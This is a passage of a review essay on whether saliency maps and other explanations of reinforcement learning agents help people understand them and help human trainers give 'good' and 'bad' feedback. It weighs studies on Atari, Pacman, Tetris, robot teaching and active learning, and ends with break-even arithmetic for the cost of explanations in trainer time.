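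### Checking a map against a known cause

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI scans, calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. This is hard to check because, as *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) points out, nobody knows a deep network's true reason for a decision, so there is nothing to compare a saliency map with.

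Greydanus and colleagues got around this by giving agents a known reason for their moves. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert agent would most probably make, and trained agents to predict that move. Control agents had the same training, but their hint pixels were random. After 3 million frames, both kinds of agent scored at least as well as people, and Greydanus and colleagues couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. With the saliency maps, they could clearly tell them apart in all three games. This is good evidence that the method can find a cause, but the hint pixels were unusually easy to find because they were enough on their own to predict the expert's move and were separate from everything else on the screen. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* notes that this was the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps.

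A weaker check is whether the map depends on what the network has learned. If random numbers replace the trained weights, the map should change. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Adebayo and others showed that saliency methods can fail this test. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, applied it to their own maps of agents playing Pacman, randomizing one layer after another from the output backwards. The maps did depend on the weights, but not enough on those of the last layers, which turn the features into a value for each action. As a result, the maps depended little on which action the agent had chosen. This is a serious drawback for a trainer, who has to judge one particular action.

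Other tests remove the regions a map marks as important and measure how much performance drops. In a benchmark by Hooker and others, which *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* also describes, several methods did hardly better than a random ranking. The results of removal tests also depend on the size of the removed pieces and what replaces them.

### Testing a claim by changing the game

People usually take a saliency map to show what the agent is aiming at or avoiding, as well as which regions matter to it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps. Forty of them offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with any further evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent shot at a diver because it had "misunderstood" the diver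 as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues propose a way to test such claims. The researcher first writes the claim in a fixed form, stating which objects are salient, what the agent has therefore learned to recognize, and what behaviour results. The researcher then changes the game while preserving whatever the claim is about. If the claim is right, the pattern of saliency should survive the change. Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which the researcher can move any object. Changing the game itself avoids a weakness of blurring, which creates images the game could never produce, so the network's output on them may mean little.

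Atrey and colleagues first tested Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Good players open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around above it and destroys many bricks. A trained agent's saliency map was bright around the tunnel. To test whether this meant the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, they shifted the wall and its tunnel sideways. The tunnel's saliency faded when it moved left and grew when it moved right. Mirroring the wall, ball and paddle together didn't restore the original pattern. The brightness depended on where the tunnel was, so the map was not evidence that the agent aimed at tunnels in general.

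The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, perhaps because the agent used it to keep its place in a memorized route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero from time to time, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, but they hardly affected the saliency of the score. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 and was significant for only one of the four.

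In the third test, enemies in Amidar seemed to become brighter on the saliency map as they came closer to the player. Over 1,000 frames of play, this relationship was weak, and its direction varied between enemies. When Atrey and colleagues intervened in the game to move the enemies, the correlations between distance and saliency were all close to zero, between −0.07 and 0.04.

They conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring and can't explain behaviour without other evidence. However, their results cast more doubt on people's interpretations of the maps than on the maps themselves. The Amidar map correctly marked the score as important, since changing it disrupted the agent's play, but didn't show how the agent used it. The Breakout map may have accurately shown a network that responds to tunnels only on one side.

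A trainer could easily make the same mistake in Enduro. If the saliency map highlights the car ahead whenever the agent brakes, the trainer would naturally conclude that the agent brakes for any car ahead, but it may do so only in the left lane. The trainer can't move the cars to test this, but can wait for a similar scene in the other lane before accepting the explanation.

### Maps of an agent that still plays badly

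A trainer mostly watches an agent that plays badly, because once it plays well the training is nearly over. But researchers usually make saliency maps of agents that have finished learning. Greydanus and colleagues also saved some agents during training, and found that the maps for Breakout and Space Invaders were unfocused at first. Their snapshots were ten million frames apart, though, so they don't show what would change during a 15-minute session with a trainer.

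Rosynski and colleagues applied six gradient-based methods to agents playing Breakout and Seaquest, where the player's submarine has to surface for oxygen. They examined one Seaquest agent early in training, after 325 episodes, when about three-quarters of its moves had been random, and again after 5,300 episodes.

Guided backpropagation gave the clearest and steadiest maps overall, and they became sharper as agents improved. On poorly trained agents, Grad-CAM maps had less noise but were often inverted, with the important objects dark. A new variant, G1Grad-CAM, applies the rule from guided backpropagation to Grad-CAM. Its maps were the easiest to interpret after 325 episodes but had no visible highlights after 5,300. A trainer who used the best method at each stage would therefore have to switch methods during training, with no obvious sign of when to do so.

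Rosynski and colleagues compared the maps by eye and counted a map as good if it highlighted the fish, the divers and the submarine. This rewards maps that match a person's idea of the game, whether or not they are faithful to the agent. A method that outlined every object would do well even on an agent that responded to none of them. Adebayo and others had suspected that guided backpropagation does something like this. Rosynski and colleagues reject that suspicion for reinforcement learning based on how the maps differed between agents, rather than on a test that randomizes the weights.

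They also expected Grad-CAM, which computes its map for a particular action, to highlight the fish that the agent was chasing or fleeing, but they saw no connection between the highlights and the action. One agent's map highlighted the oxygen bar as the oxygen ran out, although the agent had never learned to surface. A trainer might conclude that the agent knows what to do about its oxygen, but it has only learned that the bar predicts the end of the episode.

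The maps were more useful to the programmers. They showed recognizable features after 325 episodes, while the rewards showed no learning until about 1,500. The maps also exposed two programming errors, which a trainer with two keys could not have fixed. The network was scoring over 3,000 points despite these errors.

Early maps may also look strange to a trainer because they do not yet highlight the places where people look. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2021 study in which agents' saliency maps on Atari games gradually came to resemble human gaze as the agents' performance improved. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that comparing maps with human gaze can help explain an agent's failures. A poor agent's map should therefore look wrong, and a trainer who knows this could use it as a warning. But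 in pilot tests by Huber and colleagues, some people without a technical background thought an agent was good when its map was bright in many places, because it seemed to be considering more information, when in fact it had not yet learned which information was important.

### Spotting the agent with the hints

Greydanus and colleagues showed their two kinds of Breakout agent to 31 students. The students first watched videos of both agents playing, then watched the same videos with saliency maps, and answered the same questions each time. One question was which agent had the more robust strategy:

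| | Can't tell | Agent with hints | Control agent (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with map | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

The number of students who chose correctly rose from 11 to 18. With the maps, 21 students also recognized that the first agent relied mainly on the hint pixels.

This is the most encouraging result for a trainer, because the maps revealed a fault that nobody could see in the agent's play. But everyone watched the plain videos first, so part of the gain may come from seeing the agents a second time, and Greydanus and colleagues report no statistical test. The fault was also very conspicuous, a row of dots that didn't belong in the game, yet 13 of the 31 students still didn't pick the control agent.

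### Describing the agent and predicting its next move

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, ran a larger and better controlled experiment. They recruited 124 students who had never taken a course in AI and divided them into four groups. All of them followed an agent through 14 decisions in a simple strategy game, where it had to attack an object in one of four quadrants of the map. Before each decision, participants predicted the target. Afterwards they saw what the agent did, together with one of these:

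- no explanation
- saliency maps
- *reward bars*, which split the Q-value of each action into parts, such as points for damaging enemies and points lost for damaging allies
- both saliency maps and reward bars

To make the maps, the software perturbed whole objects instead of blurring pixels. For example, it removed a tank or turned a friend into an enemy, then measured the change in each part of the Q-value.

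At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (F(1,59) = 8.37, p = 0.005). By the usual conversion from F values, the explanations account for about 12 percent of the variation in scores across these two groups. Comparing everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who didn't gives about 5 percent (p = 0.012), and the same comparison for saliency maps gives about 2 percent, though that difference was not significant (p = 0.086).

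Reward bars and saliency maps also helped people notice different things. Eight people noticed that the agent expected penalties for harming allies even when it attacked enemies, and all eight had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps.

Predictions did not improve in the same way. Accuracy depended mostly on the situation, and no group got better with practice. On some counterintuitive decisions, no group did better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. On three decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with none the most accurate. One participant with both explanations considered the agent's health, the difference between friend and enemy, and the enemies' health, and predicted wrongly, while a participant with none just chose the weakest enemy and was right.

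The combined explanations took a long time to use. At every decision, participants who saw both maps and bars needed more extra time than the maps alone and the bars alone added together. They also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together, even though they had at least eight minutes per decision. A trainer in the Enduro study had less than a second or two per judgment, if the study's counts are interpreted in the way that implies the fastest pace. At that pace, even a much simpler map would have to be readable almost at a glance.

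### Choosing scenes or highlighting pixels

Huber and colleagues tested saliency maps on video, which is closer to what a trainer sees. They trained three Pacman agents with different rewards. One had the normal reward, one earned points only for power pills, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it. Their 134 online participants watched a short summary of each agent's play, with or without a green saliency map. Half of the summaries showed randomly chosen scenes. The other half used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that picks varied scenes in which the best action has a much higher Q-value than the second best.

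Participants had to select the objects that mattered most to each agent, describe its strategy, and choose the better player in three pairs of agents. Higher scores are better, and the p-values are for the hypothesis that maps help:

| | Without map | With map | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting objects, random scenes | 1.50 | 0.73 | 0.965 |
| Selecting objects, chosen scenes | 2.50 | 2.55 | 0.514 |
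| Better player, random scenes | 54% | 65% | 0.062 |
| Better player, chosen scenes | 70% | 71% | 0.307 |
| Describing strategy, chosen scenes | 1.50 | 2.13 | 0.088 |

None of the improvements is significant. The two largest, in choosing the better player from random scenes and in describing strategies, have effect sizes (rank-biserial correlations) of about 0.2. This means that a randomly chosen person with the map does better than a randomly chosen person without it about 60 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

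In the first row, which covers random scenes, the maps may have made people worse at identifying what mattered to the agent. The p-value of 0.965 comes from a one-sided test, so a test for harm would have given about 0.035. With this many comparisons, one such result could be chance. But it deserves more attention than Huber and colleagues give it, because random scenes are the closest to ordinary play, which is what a trainer usually watches.

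Choosing the scenes well helped much more. It raised the object score from 1.50 to 2.50 without maps (p = 0.008, effect size 0.34) and from 0.73 to 2.55 with maps (effect size 0.58). It works by showing people more informative behaviour, and they don't have to learn anything new to use it.

Even in the groups that saw the green highlighting, fewer than a third of the reasons participants gave for their answers mentioned it. Some participants found the highlighting hard to follow while the video was playing, although they could pause it. Huber and colleagues also suspect that maps of an agent are harder to interpret than maps of an image classifier, because the viewer has to work out how the highlighted object affects a whole sequence of actions rather than just recognize it.

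### A picture of what the agent expected

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, explain an agent's behavior with a generated image rather than a heat map. The image shows the situation in which the agent would have done what the user wanted. Their agent has a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after an action. They trained a second network to predict the earlier situation from an action and its outcome. If the user expected the agent to pick up an ingredient, the first network predicts the result of doing so, and the second generates an image of the situation that would have led to that result.

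They tested this with 70 online participants and agents that made coffee in a simple virtual world. Each agent had trained in a layout that never changed. Singh and colleagues then removed, moved or blocked an object so that the agent failed or took a roundabout route. Participants watched a video and four snapshots, and 37 of them also saw a generated image beside each snapshot. They had to name the object and what had happened to it, choosing from lists with 16 possible combinations:

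| What had changed | Correct without images | Correct with images | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 3% | 27% | 11.9 |
| Essential object moved | 33% | 86% | 12.8 |
| Essential object blocked | 27% | 62% | 4.4 |
| Essential object removed | 42% | 84% | 7.0 |
| All four | 27% | 65% | 5.1 |

An odds ratio of 5.1 means the odds of a correct answer were about five times as high with the images. The overall figure treats each person's four answers as independent, but the difference is significant in every row (p < 0.006), so it doesn't depend on that assumption. The group with images also reported a lower workload on a standard questionnaire and took no longer per task (3.6 minutes, compared with 3.7). Unlike the students with both explanations in Anderson and colleagues' experiment, they benefited without an obvious drawback.

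This is by far the largest effect in these studies, and much of it is due to the study design. Singh and colleagues trained the agents on only one layout, deliberately overfitting them so that failures would have a single known cause. The generated images therefore tend to show the world as it was before the change, and participants can find the cause by comparing two pictures. An agent that is still learning usually fails because it has not yet learned what to do, and its world model is also unfinished, so the generated image could be wrong or show nothing unusual.

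Participants in these four studies did not train the agents, but answered questions about them after they had finished learning. Better understanding would help training only if it changed how a trainer uses the two keys, and it may not. A trainer will press "bad" when the agent walks to the wrong place, whether or not they have worked out that it went there because an ingredient was moved.

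## Does showing trainers what the agent is doing improve the training?

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether showing trainers saliency maps improves training from evaluative feedback. A direct test would have people train deep agents with "good" and "bad" feedback, show only some of the trainers their agent's saliency map, and compare the resulting agents. As of October 2026, no such experiment seems to be available as a preprint, although one may exist in a journal or under a different name.

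In the most similar experiments, trainers saw something other than a saliency map, taught in a different way, or taught a model that wasn't a reinforcement learning agent. These experiments still bear on several ways a saliency map could affect a trainer. It could help the trainer find the cause of a mistake or notice situations in which the agent needs more feedback. But it could also make the trainer too ready to accept the agent's judgment (*anchoring*), distract the trainer from the agent's play, or lead the trainer to reward the agent for a map that looks right rather than for a correct action.

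### Software for an experiment nobody has run

Chouliaras, Connolly and Chatzopoulos (2026) write in *Themis* that the potential of explainable AI in training from human feedback "remains largely untapped". Their open-source software, also called Themis, is meant to make research on this easier. It trains agents in more than 200 environments, including Atari games, using people's choices between two clips, and it can add an explanation to each clip before a person chooses. It includes three explanation methods. Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a network's output, and TracInCP estimates which training examples influenced that output most. Researchers can add other methods, and a web platform shows the clips to participants and collects their choices.

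The reported tests involved no human trainers. In Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout, a synthetic trainer always preferred the clip with the higher game reward, and the resulting agents did about as well as agents trained on the reward itself, sometimes better. Up to 1,000 scripted bots at a time tested the web platform by logging in, watching clips and sending answers. Chouliaras and colleagues mention that the explanations made no difference to the training results and only made the experiments longer. The synthetic trainer never looks at the explanations, so they couldn't have changed the training results, and this isn't evidence against showing explanations to people.

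The evidence that explanations help is also disputed. Chouliaras and colleagues cite a 2021 study of human-machine teams by Paleja and others as showing that explanations improve collaboration. Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, cite the same study to warn that explanations can add to a person's mental load and leave performance no better, or even worse. Both may be right if explanations help some people and hinder others.

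An experiment with Themis would need a third group of trainers who see a fake map, such as one computed from a network with random weights. Otherwise, the trainers with the real map might do better only because something new on the screen kept them interested. In a Tetris experiment, a simple bar chart kept people training much longer.

### Two bar charts above a Tetris board

*Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, by Li, Whiteson and colleagues, describes that experiment, which is the closest to the missing one because the trainers gave evaluative feedback. Three of the four researchers also ran the museum study. Participants trained TAMER agents over the internet, as often as they liked for seven days, by pressing one key for "good" and another for "bad". The agents relied on 46 features of the board that researchers had chosen, such as the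 height of each column, rather than on deep learning. Li and colleagues recruited 70 people and analysed the data of 51, leaving out those who never started or who trained several agents by mistake.

Sixteen trainers saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a bar chart of the number of lines the agent had cleared in each game so far. The remaining 19 saw a similar chart of how uncertain the agent was about each move. Li and colleagues expected both charts to bring more feedback and better agents. The p-values in the table compare each group with the trainers who had no chart, whose agents cleared 926.5 lines per game at the end of training:

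| | Performance chart | Uncertainty chart |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | 2.2 times more (p < 0.02) | 1.3 times more (p = 0.05) |
| Steps of play during training | 5.7 times more (p < 0.01) | 2.7 times more (p = 0.076) |
| Keypresses | 1.7 times more (p = 0.03) | 3.9 times more (p < 0.02) |
| Lines per game at the end | 1,241.8 (p = 0.27) | 645.1 (p = 0.24) |

("Times more" follows Li and colleagues' wording and may mean "times as much".)

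Trainers who saw the uncertainty chart gave the most feedback, but their agents cleared 30 percent fewer lines than the agents of trainers who had no chart. Agents whose trainers saw the performance chart cleared 34 percent more.

However, neither difference in lines cleared is statistically significant. The p-values are also one-sided, so the usual two-sided ones would be about twice as high. The t-values of about 1.7 printed beside them are the thresholds for significance, not the results. Li and colleagues point out that one group did consistently better and the other consistently worse during training, but this adds little because every point on a curve comes from the same trainers. The experiment is good evidence that a display changes how much feedback people give, but only weak evidence that it changes how well the agent learns.

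If the drop with the uncertainty chart is real, the way the software computed uncertainty may explain it. The height of the bar was

$$U = 0.55\,d_1 + 0.30\,d_2 + 0.15\,d_3$$

where $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are the distances from the current board to the three most similar boards that had already received feedback. Suppose these distances are 4, 6 and 10, so that the bar stands at 5.5. If the trainer presses a key, the current board becomes its own nearest neighbour, the distances change to 0, 4 and 6, and the bar drops to 2.1. It drops just as far for "good" as for "bad", and whether or not the judgment is correct. A trainer who wants a shorter bar can get one by pressing either key.

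Li and colleagues suspect that some trainers did this. They quote a maxim from the study of organizations, "you get what you measure", meaning that people work on the number they can see and neglect other goals. The trainers with the uncertainty chart gave feedback on a much wider range of boards than the trainers with the performance chart, and those whose feedback was more focused had better agents.

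To test the idea, the researchers added random judgments to the recorded sessions of trainers without a chart, for some of the moves that had received none. When they did this with a probability of 25 percent, the resulting agents cleared about as many lines as those from the uncertainty group and had about the same average uncertainty. After the first 400 steps, however, a probability of 50 percent fitted the uncertainty better. The simulation shows that random keypresses could produce such a drop, but not that trainers pressed keys at random, because the researchers tried several probabilities and picked the one that fitted.

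In the uncertainty group, trainers who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire tended to have worse agents (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). Perhaps they wanted to reassure an agent that seemed uncertain. But the paper reports 24 correlations, and this one is based on about a dozen people.

Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which the agent's gaze revealed its uncertainty and the actions it might take next. Trainers gave less redundant guidance, but the agent did not learn any better. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, apparently describing the same line of work, report that people gave more feedback when the agent looked uncertain and that this improved its exploration. The two accounts therefore differ on whether the display helped the agent.

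### Showing trainers where the agent fails

The uncertainty chart directed trainers to boards unfamiliar to the agent, whether or not it played them badly. A display can also show the agent's failures directly. The evidence on such displays comes from teaching by demonstration.

Gu and colleagues asked 26 university staff and students to teach a simulated robot to reach one of two goals in a grid world. Participants steered the robot through five examples per round, for up to ten rounds. After each round, the software inferred a reward function from the examples and computed a policy. One group then watched five *explanatory trajectories*, which were simulated runs of the robot following that policy. The other group saw none until the end. Both groups saw a performance score (the percentage of squares from which the robot would reach a goal), so the score alone can't explain a difference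 between them.

The software kept the proportion of successes and failures in the five runs close to the robot's overall record, but rounded the number of failures up, so participants still saw failures when they had become rare. If the robot failed from 10 percent of the squares, the exact share of five runs would be half a run, so the participant saw one failure and four successes.

Every participant who watched the runs ended up with a robot that reached a goal from every square. In the other group, six people used all ten rounds, and four of them never trained a robot that could do this. The group that watched the runs also needed significantly fewer demonstrations and understood the robot better. After the first round, they correctly predicted the robot's destination in an average of 3.3 out of 5 cases, compared with 1.9 in the other group. At the end, the averages were 4.8 and 3.9.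 Gu and colleagues lost six participants' destination data to a processing error. The groups didn't differ significantly in how mentally demanding they found the task.

The participants' comments suggest that watching the runs helped them see the robot's weak spots. One person who saw only the score gave up when it stopped changing. Another, who had watched the runs, noticed that the robot had trouble when it started from the other side of the grid.

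Gu and colleagues' participants saw the robot act on its own during teaching only if they were shown the runs, but a trainer who gives evaluative feedback watches the agent act throughout. Ordinary evaluative training therefore already provides much of what helped in their study. Software could still help by choosing better scenes to show. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier study by Sena and Howard in which watching the robot improved teaching only when the runs showed how far its policy generalized. Runs from places that the person had already taught, or had picked, made no significant difference. This fits with Huber and colleagues' finding that well-chosen scenes helped viewers more than saliency maps did.

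Watching a failure doesn't always reveal what went wrong. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, had 12 people teach a real robot arm to carry a mug across a table by guiding it with their hands. The arm had to keep the mug upright and low, and stay away from a laptop and from people. It had already learned from demonstrations that neglected one of these objectives. Before the new demonstrations, the robot did one of three things:

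- It asked for demonstrations without further comment.
- It first carried out the task as it had learned it (a *rollout*).
- It named the neglected objective in a sentence.

Each person went through all three conditions, in varying order, and gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. Merker and colleagues then measured how much the new demonstrations improved the robot's learned reward function, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test trajectories. With the verbal explanation, the reward function improved by 0.021. It got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after a rollout. The explanation's advantage over each alternative is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but is only about 4 percent of the range.

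But the learning algorithm also treated the conditions differently. After a verbal explanation, it gave extra weight to the named objective in the new demonstrations, on the assumption that the person had concentrated on it. Without this weighting, the reward function got worse by 0.017 even with the explanation. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the weighting rather than from better demonstrations.

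The explanation did change what people tried to teach. After seeing it, most participants reported emphasizing the objective it named, but after a rollout they often emphasized the wrong one. The explanation was always correct because the experimenters had set it, whereas a robot that has to find its own weaknesses might get them wrong. Participants rated their workload about the same in all three conditions. Five preferred the explanation, five preferred the rollout and two preferred no guidance.

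A saliency map is probably more like the rollout than the sentence, because the trainer has to infer the fault from it. If people can watch a robot pass too close to a laptop and still misidentify the problem, they may also misidentify it from a saliency map. This is a conjecture, since Merker and colleagues didn't test saliency maps.

### Agreeing with the model's reasons

The best evidence for anchoring comes from research on data labelling. In *active learning*, a model selects the examples it is least sure about for a person to label. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) tested whether also showing the person the model's reasons helps. Their 36 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, used census details such as age, education and occupation to judge whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Each participant labelled 20 examples for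 a model that had barely started learning and 20 for one that had learned from about 200 labels.

A third of the participants saw only the person's details. Another third also saw the model's prediction and said whether it was correct. The last third saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five features that contributed most to it. The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The contributions were therefore exact, so the problem of unfaithful saliency maps didn't arise.

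| | Details only | With prediction | With prediction and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model: gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 13.7 | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| Early model: labels that matched its prediction | 55.0% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| Early model: labels that were correct | 66.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Later model: labels that matched its prediction | 47.9% | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| Later model: labels that were correct | 54.2% | 58.8% | 55.0% |

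The reasons did not make the model learn better. Its gains in accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, and the later model hardly improved in any of them. Participants who saw reasons agreed with the model most often, but they weren't correct more often.

The effect of the reasons also depended on how well participants had done on 20 practice questions (p = 0.03). Those who had done well gave more accurate labels with the reasons than with the prediction alone, while those who had done badly gave less accurate ones. Those who had done badly were also more likely to accept a wrong prediction when it came with reasons (p = 0.05). The comparison group saw the prediction too, so the reasons themselves seem to have been persuasive. Each group had only 12 people, or about six in each half when split by practice score, so this result needs to be replicated.

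A trainer could be anchored in a similar way. Someone who isn't sure whether the Enduro agent should have braked might see the car ahead highlighted on the map, take that as a good reason for braking, and press "good". Trainers who know the game least would be most at risk, which is a problem because evaluative feedback appeals partly by requiring little expertise.

The reasons did help participants judge how far to trust the model. On a five-point scale, those who saw reasons rated their trust in the early model at 2.42 and in the later one at 2.99, and this rise differed significantly from the change among people who saw only the details (p = 0.03). Ghai and colleagues suggest that judging trust in this way could help people decide when to stop teaching. However, the reasons significantly increased the reported workload, but only for people with some experience of AI, and made the task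 less satisfying for people who don't enjoy hard thinking.

Trainers may also put too much trust in their own feedback. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) describes an online study in which people compared a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour before and after an update, side by side. By default, they assumed that feedback always helps. The study tested several ways of choosing which scenes to show, and people judged the updates more accurately when the scenes clearly contrasted the old and new policies. A trainer who saw such a comparison could notice that their recent feedback had made the agent worse, but would not necessarily give better feedback afterwards.

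### What can a trainer do with a diagnosis?

Most of the students in Greydanus and colleagues' study first thought that the agent with the hint pixels relied mainly on the ball, and the maps corrected this mistake. But understanding an agent better doesn't always help people predict its moves. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people who saw maps of the objects that mattered to an agent predicted its next move correctly 58.0 percent of the time, versus 56.5 percent for people who saw only screenshots. The difference was not significant, although participants could match the maps to the right game scenes and so must have understood them to some extent.

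A trainer who has found the cause can still only press "good" or "bad", and using those keys to judge the map could make the agent worse. Suppose the agent correctly brakes behind the slow car, but the map is bright on the score display, and the trainer presses "bad" because the reason is wrong. TAMER applies that feedback to the action, so it lowers the feedback it predicts for braking, and the agent becomes less likely to brake when it should. A trainer could also make the opposite mistake and press "good" because the map is bright on the car in the left lane, just as the agent steers into it.

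It is still conjecture that saliency maps lead trainers to reward an agent for attending to the right things rather than for acting well, since no experiment has shown this. The nearest evidence is the uncertainty chart in Tetris, where trainers may have focused on changing the bar at the expense of the agent's play. The pilot participants who thought an agent was good because its map was bright in many places also show how easily a map's appearance can affect judgment.

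The safer response is to judge the action as usual and use the map to decide what to watch for. If the agent seems to brake because of the score display, the trainer can watch for similar traffic with a different score and press "bad" if the agent doesn't brake. This works only if such a scene comes up, or if the software lets the trainer ask for one.

A map could also divide the trainer's attention, but the existing studies don't test this well because no participant had to follow a moving game and a changing heat map at the same time, as a trainer would during live play. Gu and colleagues' participants watched the runs between rounds of teaching, and Merker and colleagues' participants heard the explanation before they moved the arm. Neither group reported a significantly higher workload. Ghai and colleagues' participants had to spend at least 10 seconds on each example. Anderson and colleagues'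 students sometimes ran out of time even with minutes for each decision, so a problem at game speed is reasonable to expect, though nobody seems to have measured it in trainers. Showing the map only in a replay that the trainer can pause would reduce the risk.

### Letting the trainer correct the explanation

An explanation may be more useful if the trainer can respond to it. Ghai and colleagues let the participants who saw explanations rate and comment on them, separately from the label. Ratings were higher when the model's prediction was correct than when it was wrong (p < 0.01), so they carried some information about the model's errors.

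The participants wrote 258 comments, of which about 45 percent were too vague to use. Most of the others asked for specific changes. In 81 comments, people wanted a feature, such as being married, to count for more or less. Another 28 asked to add or remove a feature or reverse its effect. Participants who saw only the prediction mostly wrote about the person's occupation, so showing the reasons for the prediction drew out a wider range of knowledge.

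However, the model could learn only from the labels. The other information went unused, which may be part of why the explanations didn't improve its accuracy. Ghai and colleagues mention a method by Teso and Kersting that can use one kind of correction. When a person says a feature is irrelevant, the software creates counterexamples like those that Schramowski and colleagues later tested on images.

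A similar exchange is possible in a game. The software could show the agent's saliency map in a paused replay. The trainer could press "good" or "bad" for the action, then correct the map by crossing out the score display or adding a car it had missed. EXPAND could use the corrected map instead of its boxes and blur everything outside the highlighted areas. Because the trainer could correct the map separately, the two keys could still rate only the action. The algorithm would also receive information about what the trainer was responding to, which produced most of the benefit in Merker and colleagues' experiment.

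As far as the published work shows, no one has tested whether showing trainers what the agent is doing improves training from evaluative feedback. Guan and colleagues studied only explanations from the trainer to the agent, which Chouliaras and colleagues call "the exact opposite" of explaining the agent to people.

A trainer who starts from the agent's map may anchor on it, correcting the bright regions but overlooking an important object that the map leaves dark. EXPAND would then train the network to ignore that object, as it does when a trainer forgets to box one. Starting with all the detected objects selected, as the Enduro interface does, avoids this error, but the trainer then sees nothing about the agent. Software could do both by overlaying the agent's map and selecting every detected object by default.

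## When does an explanation repay the trainer's time?

A trainer who draws a box could have spent those seconds on another judgment. Suppose an agent needs $N$ plain judgments to reach a given standard, and each takes the trainer $t$ seconds. An explanation adds $e$ seconds to each judgment but reduces the number the agent needs to $N'$. Explaining saves the trainer time only if

$$N'(t+e) < Nt, \quad\text{which means}\quad \frac{N'}{N} < \frac{t}{t+e}$$

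If a judgment takes time $t$ and explaining it adds time $e$, explanations save the trainer time only when they reduce the number of judgments by a fraction greater than $e/(t+e)$. If explaining takes as long as judging, the agent has to need fewer than half as many judgments. If explanations reduce the number of judgments by a third, they save time only when explaining adds less than 50 percent to the time each judgment takes.

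### From half-hour trial to hand-drawn box

In EXPAND's trial with human trainers, each judgment took about 19 percent longer with an explanation (2,026 in half an hour, compared with 2,405 without). At that rate, explanations save the trainer time only if they reduce the number of judgments needed by more than about 16 percent.

These percentages are the same whether the totals count keypresses or labelled images, provided that each keypress labelled the same number of images under both methods. But the time an explanation added depends on which was counted. If the totals count keypresses, it added 0.14 seconds. If they count images, and each keypress labelled 36, it added about 5 seconds. The second figure seems more plausible, unless the trainers could usually leave the suggested boxes as they were.

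Guan and colleagues don't report how many judgments each agent needed to reach the same score, so we can't check the 16 percent directly. But the EXPAND agents did better after the same amount of trainer time, which suggests that the explanations saved more time than they took in this small trial. In the simulated Pixel-Taxi and Pong trials, EXPAND agents needed 35 percent fewer judgments. At the pace of the Enduro trial, that reduction would cut the trainer's total time by 23 percent.

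The result changes if the trainer has to draw every box by hand. If a judgment takes 1 second and a box takes 4, the number of judgments has to fall by more than 80 percent for the boxes to save time. If it falls by 35 percent, a session that took 10 minutes without boxes would take 32.5.

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, measured how long people take to mark images without a detector. They showed 72 participants pictures with one-word captions. In one part of the test, participants gave each caption a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In another, they selected the grid squares that best justified the caption. Selecting squares took significantly longer (p < 0.01). Participants didn't also rate the caption in that part, so a trainer who had to do both would probably take even longer.

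The trainer could save time by explaining only some judgments. With a box for one judgment in five, the average added time falls from 4 seconds to 0.8, and the required reduction falls from 80 to 44 percent. But the agent gets fewer boxes to learn from, and Guan and colleagues didn't test how much of the benefit would remain.

Drawing boxes also adds proportionally less time when the trainer judges rarely, because $t$ includes the time spent watching. If a trainer watches for 9 seconds before each 1-second judgment, pausing for 4 seconds to draw a box lengthens the session by 40 percent. The break-even reduction is then 29 percent.

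### How good does the object detector have to be?

An object detector replaces most of the drawing with checking. Suppose the trainer needs 0.2 seconds to check the suggested boxes and 4 seconds to draw a missing one, and a plain judgment again takes 1 second. The last column assumes that explanations reduce the number of judgments by 35 percent:

| Judgments that need a hand-drawn box | Average added time | Reduction needed to break even | Session length compared with plain judging |
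|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 s | 17% | 22% shorter |
| 5% | 0.4 s | 29% | 9% shorter |
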